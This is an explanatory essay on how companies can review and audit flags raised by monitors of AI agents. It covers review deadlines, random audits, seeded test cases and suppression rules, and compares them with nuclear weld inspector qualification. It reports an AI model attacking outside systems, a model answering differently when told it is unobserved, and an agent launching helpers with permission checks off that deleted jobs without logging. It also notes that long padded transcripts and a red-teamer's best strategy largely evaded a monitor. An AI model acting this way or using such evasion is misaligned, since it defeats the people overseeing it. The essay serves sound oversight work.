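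How soon a person needs to review a flag depends on how long the system runs. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person who saw a flag from the first few hours could have stopped most of it. A weekly review would usually have come too late. OpenAI has said it sends its more severe cases to a person within 30 minutes. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies publish the delay between an attack and its detection, which would let outsiders compare companies.

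A deadline can do harm if overdue flags close automatically, since flags are then treated as benign just because nobody reviewed them in time. The 457 flags that the team never reads each week raise a similar problem. If the record lists them as dismissed, the company's statistics will count them as correct decisions even though nobody reviewed them. If it lists them as unread, staff can search them later, when an incident shows them what to look for.

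### Dismissals and second readers

When Anthropic rebuilt its review of training environments, it began requiring every repaired environment to pass certification again before another training run could use it. Likewise, whenever a reviewer closes a flag because the owner has fixed the fault, someone should rerun the monitor to see whether the flag returns.

Reviewers must be able to answer "no cause found", or they will name causes they can't support, much as the inspectors in the 1985 trial reported crack depths where there was no crack. The second reviewer then receives the cases with no cause found, ideally without the first reviewer's opinion, because a plausible report makes people less likely to look for themselves.

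If every dismissal got a second reading, a team with 50 readings a week could cover only about 26 flags. Suppose the top 26 hold half of the 7.2 true cases, and two readers with partly overlapping blind spots recognise 88% of them, as in the earlier calculation for correlated tests. The team would act on 3.2 cases, compared with 4.0 when one person reads each flag. Double reading would break even only if the top 26 held almost two-thirds of the true cases.

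The team should recheck a few dismissed flags chosen at random. If only escalated flags are rechecked, reviewers learn that nobody will question a dismissal.

### What to record and whom to tell

A monitor can fill in part of the record. The self-assessments described by Zhang and colleagues include a priority score, the kind of harm a conversation involves, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason for the assessment. The reviewer adds the cause of the flag, the evidence for that cause, how much of the flag it explains, and, if the fault is real but tolerable, a date to check it again.

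Records of this kind let a company correct its earlier judgments. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low, because its risk report that month had not considered the contractor platforms where the biology filters were off. A company can revise individual dismissals in the same way only if it knows which ones depended on a mistaken belief.

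Outside reviewers need the records too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only such a report can judge whether an argument is coherent, but they can't tell whether staff closed a particular flag correctly. For the internet incidents, Anthropic has agreed to give METR, where all three reviewers work, access to transcripts and employees.

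The last step is to send reviewers the outcomes of their cases, which the fan blade inspectors never received. As of April 2026, Anthropic had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned behaviour or find effective fixes, and it expected them to be less reliable where the evidence is ambiguous. A company could start by counting how many confirmed cases led to a change and how many of those changes prevented a repeat.

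### Reading what the filter discarded

The filter in the example discarded about 9,500 flags, of which about one in 5,300 was true. An auditor who read 50 randomly chosen discarded flags a week, leaving no time for the queue, would expect to find one true case in two years.

An audit that finds nothing still gives some information, and the **rule of three** shows how much. Suppose a share p of the discarded flags is true. The chance that n random readings all turn out benign is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

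p = 3/n

So if an auditor reads 300 discarded flags and finds no true case, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are true. But 1% of 9,500 is 95 true cases, and the monitor flagged only nine true cases to begin with. The audit would rule out a disastrous filter but could not distinguish a good one from a poor one. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the auditor would have to read 3,000 flags and find no true case. The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every true case. If the auditor recognises only 80%, the limit for n flags rises to 3/(0.8n).

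Anthropic researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check the models that score training runs and behaviour tests. They selected a substantial minority at random, by keyword search, or by other methods that did not depend on the scores, and did not see many important misses. If they spent 20 of those hours on random transcripts, at ten minutes each, they read 120. Even if they found no misses in those 120, missed cases could have made up as much as 2.5% of all the transcripts.

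The auditor can find lost cases more efficiently by reading the flags most likely to include them. If half of the lost cases are among the 500 flags closest to the filter's cutoff, reading there would turn up one for about every 560 flags. This takes a tenth as much reading, but it doesn't test for cases the filter got badly wrong.

### Seeded cases

A company can measure how often the pipeline misses true cases by inserting known ones into its traffic. This takes far fewer readings than the random audit, which needs thousands because true cases are so rare. If the company inserts 30 cases and all 30 reach a reviewer, the rule of three puts the miss rate for such cases below 10%. Inserting five a week would take up a tenth of the reviewers' places and produce the 30 in six weeks, provided nobody changed the monitor or filter in the meantime.

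GovAI recommends publishing both the share of seeded cases in such tests that reach human review and the share of those that reviewers then escalate. Anthropic did report that four of five seeded cases came through one pipeline, so GovAI's criticism that it reported only how often the monitor flags them is slightly too strong. However, no company appears to have published the share escalated. OpenAI cites as evidence that its monitor caught everything employees had independently reported, but GovAI objects that employees may notice only the obvious cases.

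The results apply only to the kinds of cases the company seeded. The later version of Anthropic's prompt-and-output monitor flagged all of the company's synthetic dangerous transcripts. A METR staff member also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the monitoring system, working mostly against the earlier version. According to Anthropic, the later version largely withstood about three-quarters of this person's medium-effort strategies but caught roughly none of the attacks that used the best strategy.

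Longer transcripts also lowered the catch rate. On 20 hard cases, a nearly identical monitor caught 87%. It caught 63% when testers put 200,000 tokens of harmless text before each case (a token is a short word or part of one), and 32% when they added another 200,000 after it. Anthropic notes that the last test is less like real use, where the monitor runs many times over a long transcript. Still, a company that seeded only short, plain cases would not detect the drop.

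Real incidents are the best source of seeded cases. Staff can change the names, tools and target while keeping the pattern of conduct. They should also mix in some attacks designed by outsiders.

### How American reactor inspectors qualify

Formal examinations for inspectors have used hidden known flaws for decades. Appendix VIII of Section XI of the American boiler and pressure vessel code requires a blind test, in which the candidate examines specimens without knowing where the flaws are. The test qualifies the procedure and equipment as well as the person. The industry's research body, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), has run the programme since 1994.

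The test limits both kinds of error. Under the code's table for piping, a candidate who examines ten flawed lengths of weld and twenty sound ones must detect at least eight flaws and make no more than three false calls. A candidate who calls every length flawed would detect all ten flaws but fail for making twenty false calls. One who detects 90% of flaws and makes false calls on 5% of sound lengths would pass about 92% of the time. At the average rates from the 1985 trial, 67% detection and 21% false calls, a candidate would pass about 11% of the time.

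For reactor vessels, Sullivan and Anderson write that the code also controls which flaws the specimens contain. In specimens for the metal nearest the inner surface, at least 70% of the flaws must be cracks, and their depths must cover five ranges from about 2 to 19 mm. Candidates must measure the depths with a root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) of no more than about 4 mm. Errors of 2, −3 and 6 mm give just over 4 mm, so a candidate can fail because of one bad measurement. By 2002, EPRI had 20 vessel specimens with more than 300 flaws.

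Most candidates who failed with no more than two misses or false calls passed on another attempt after brief retraining. Allowing retakes makes a test less selective. If retraining made no difference, the average inspector from 1985 would have a 21% chance of passing in two attempts.

Inspection companies also adapt to the test. They told Sullivan and Anderson that the flaws in the test specimens determine how they develop their procedures. Most of those flaws are cracks like those that form in service, so the qualified procedures may be less sensitive than older ones to small manufacturing faults. At the Beaver Valley 2 reactor, an analysis of data from an older procedure found 19 indications in the inner 25 mm of the examined welds. Among 13 plants that used qualified procedures, the highest counts were 10 and 7, and those two plants had larger vessels. The comparison is rough, because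 analysts had re-read the Beaver Valley data at higher sensitivity and the vessels themselves may have differed.

### A test for flag reviewers

An equivalent test for flag reviewers could start with the same numbers, ten harmful transcripts and twenty benign ones that look suspicious. At 15 minutes per transcript, it would take about a day. In the running example, a reviewer exactly at the 15% false-call limit would pass on about seven benign flags a week along with four true ones, and a second reader could manage that many. The test should also grade candidates' reasons, because a candidate who closes a benign flag by inventing a cause is right only by luck.

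Somebody other than the reviewers' own managers should hold the test transcripts. EPRI guards its test data so closely that staff at the nuclear regulator could not examine the database when Sullivan and Anderson wrote in 2014. This protects the test but makes it hard for outsiders to judge. An AI company could let an outside evaluator see everything while keeping it from the reviewers and out of later models' training data. It would also need to renew the test often, because the models' behavior changes faster than the characteristics of cracks.

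Passing would show that someone can recognise harmful conduct when a third of the cases contain it. Live flags are true far less often, which makes people require stronger evidence before they report anything, so the company also needs to put seeded cases in the real queue.

The hardest part is establishing the correct answers. EPRI knows which flaws are in its specimens because technicians put them there, and it can cut a specimen open to settle any doubt. For transcripts, staff have two partial substitutes. They know what a harmful run contains if they wrote it themselves, and for a real run they have the logs, which show what the agent did but not why.

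Running the model again from the same point is the closest equivalent to sectioning, and it can overturn a first reading. An internal research model involved in the internet incidents stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in that transcript, it kept attacking in most of the new runs, so the company thinks the restraint may have been luck. A reviewer with only the original transcript would probably have found the restraint reassuring. Questioning a model afterwards is no more decisive. Claude Mythos 5, for example, admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

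Cutting through a weld can show whether that weld has a defect, but re-running an AI system shows only how often it behaves a certain way. The reviewers' test should therefore stick to questions whose answers can be checked: what the system did, whether anyone had authorised it, and whether the evidence called for escalation. It should not ask whether the model knew the target was real. Reviewers can discuss questions like that in training, where a disputed answer does no harm.

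### Rules that close flags automatically

When the same benign flag keeps coming back, someone will propose a suppression rule, which closes every flag that matches a pattern. Reviewers are best placed to suggest these rules because they see the repeats. But they should not approve a rule alone, because a broad one reduces their own workload. The owner of the flagged system should not approve one alone either.

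Before a rule takes effect, staff should run it on every true case the company has stored, real or seeded, and narrow it if it would have closed any of them. A rule that closes none of 60 true cases could still close up to 5% of similar ones. Missed cases also add up across rules. Ten rules that each close a different 1% of true cases close 10% between them.

A suppression rule's pattern should describe the benign cause, such as a particular installer with a valid signature, and not just where the traffic came from. The rule should keep logging whatever it closes so that an auditor can read a sample. The setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms did not log what it closed.

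Every rule should also expire after a set period, perhaps 90 days, or sooner if the model, its tools or the monitor changes. The flags then return to the queue unless someone repeats the test and renews the rule. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how old instructions that nobody had revisited led an agent to launch helpers with their permission checks off. One helper carried out the unlogged deletion of computing jobs mentioned earlier. Those instructions and the contractor setting were both exemptions that stayed in force after people stopped paying attention to them, though neither was strictly a suppression rule. After finding the contractor gap, Anthropic thought it more likely that it had other such problems it didn't know about.

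Any change to the second-stage filter should get the same test. Anthropic regularly updated its filters without measuring the effect on detection, although the check needs almost no reviewer time. Staff would run the old and new filters on the same 50 seeded transcripts and read only those that the old one kept and the new one discarded. Even if there were no such transcripts, the new filter could still be discarding up to 6% of the cases the old one would have kept.
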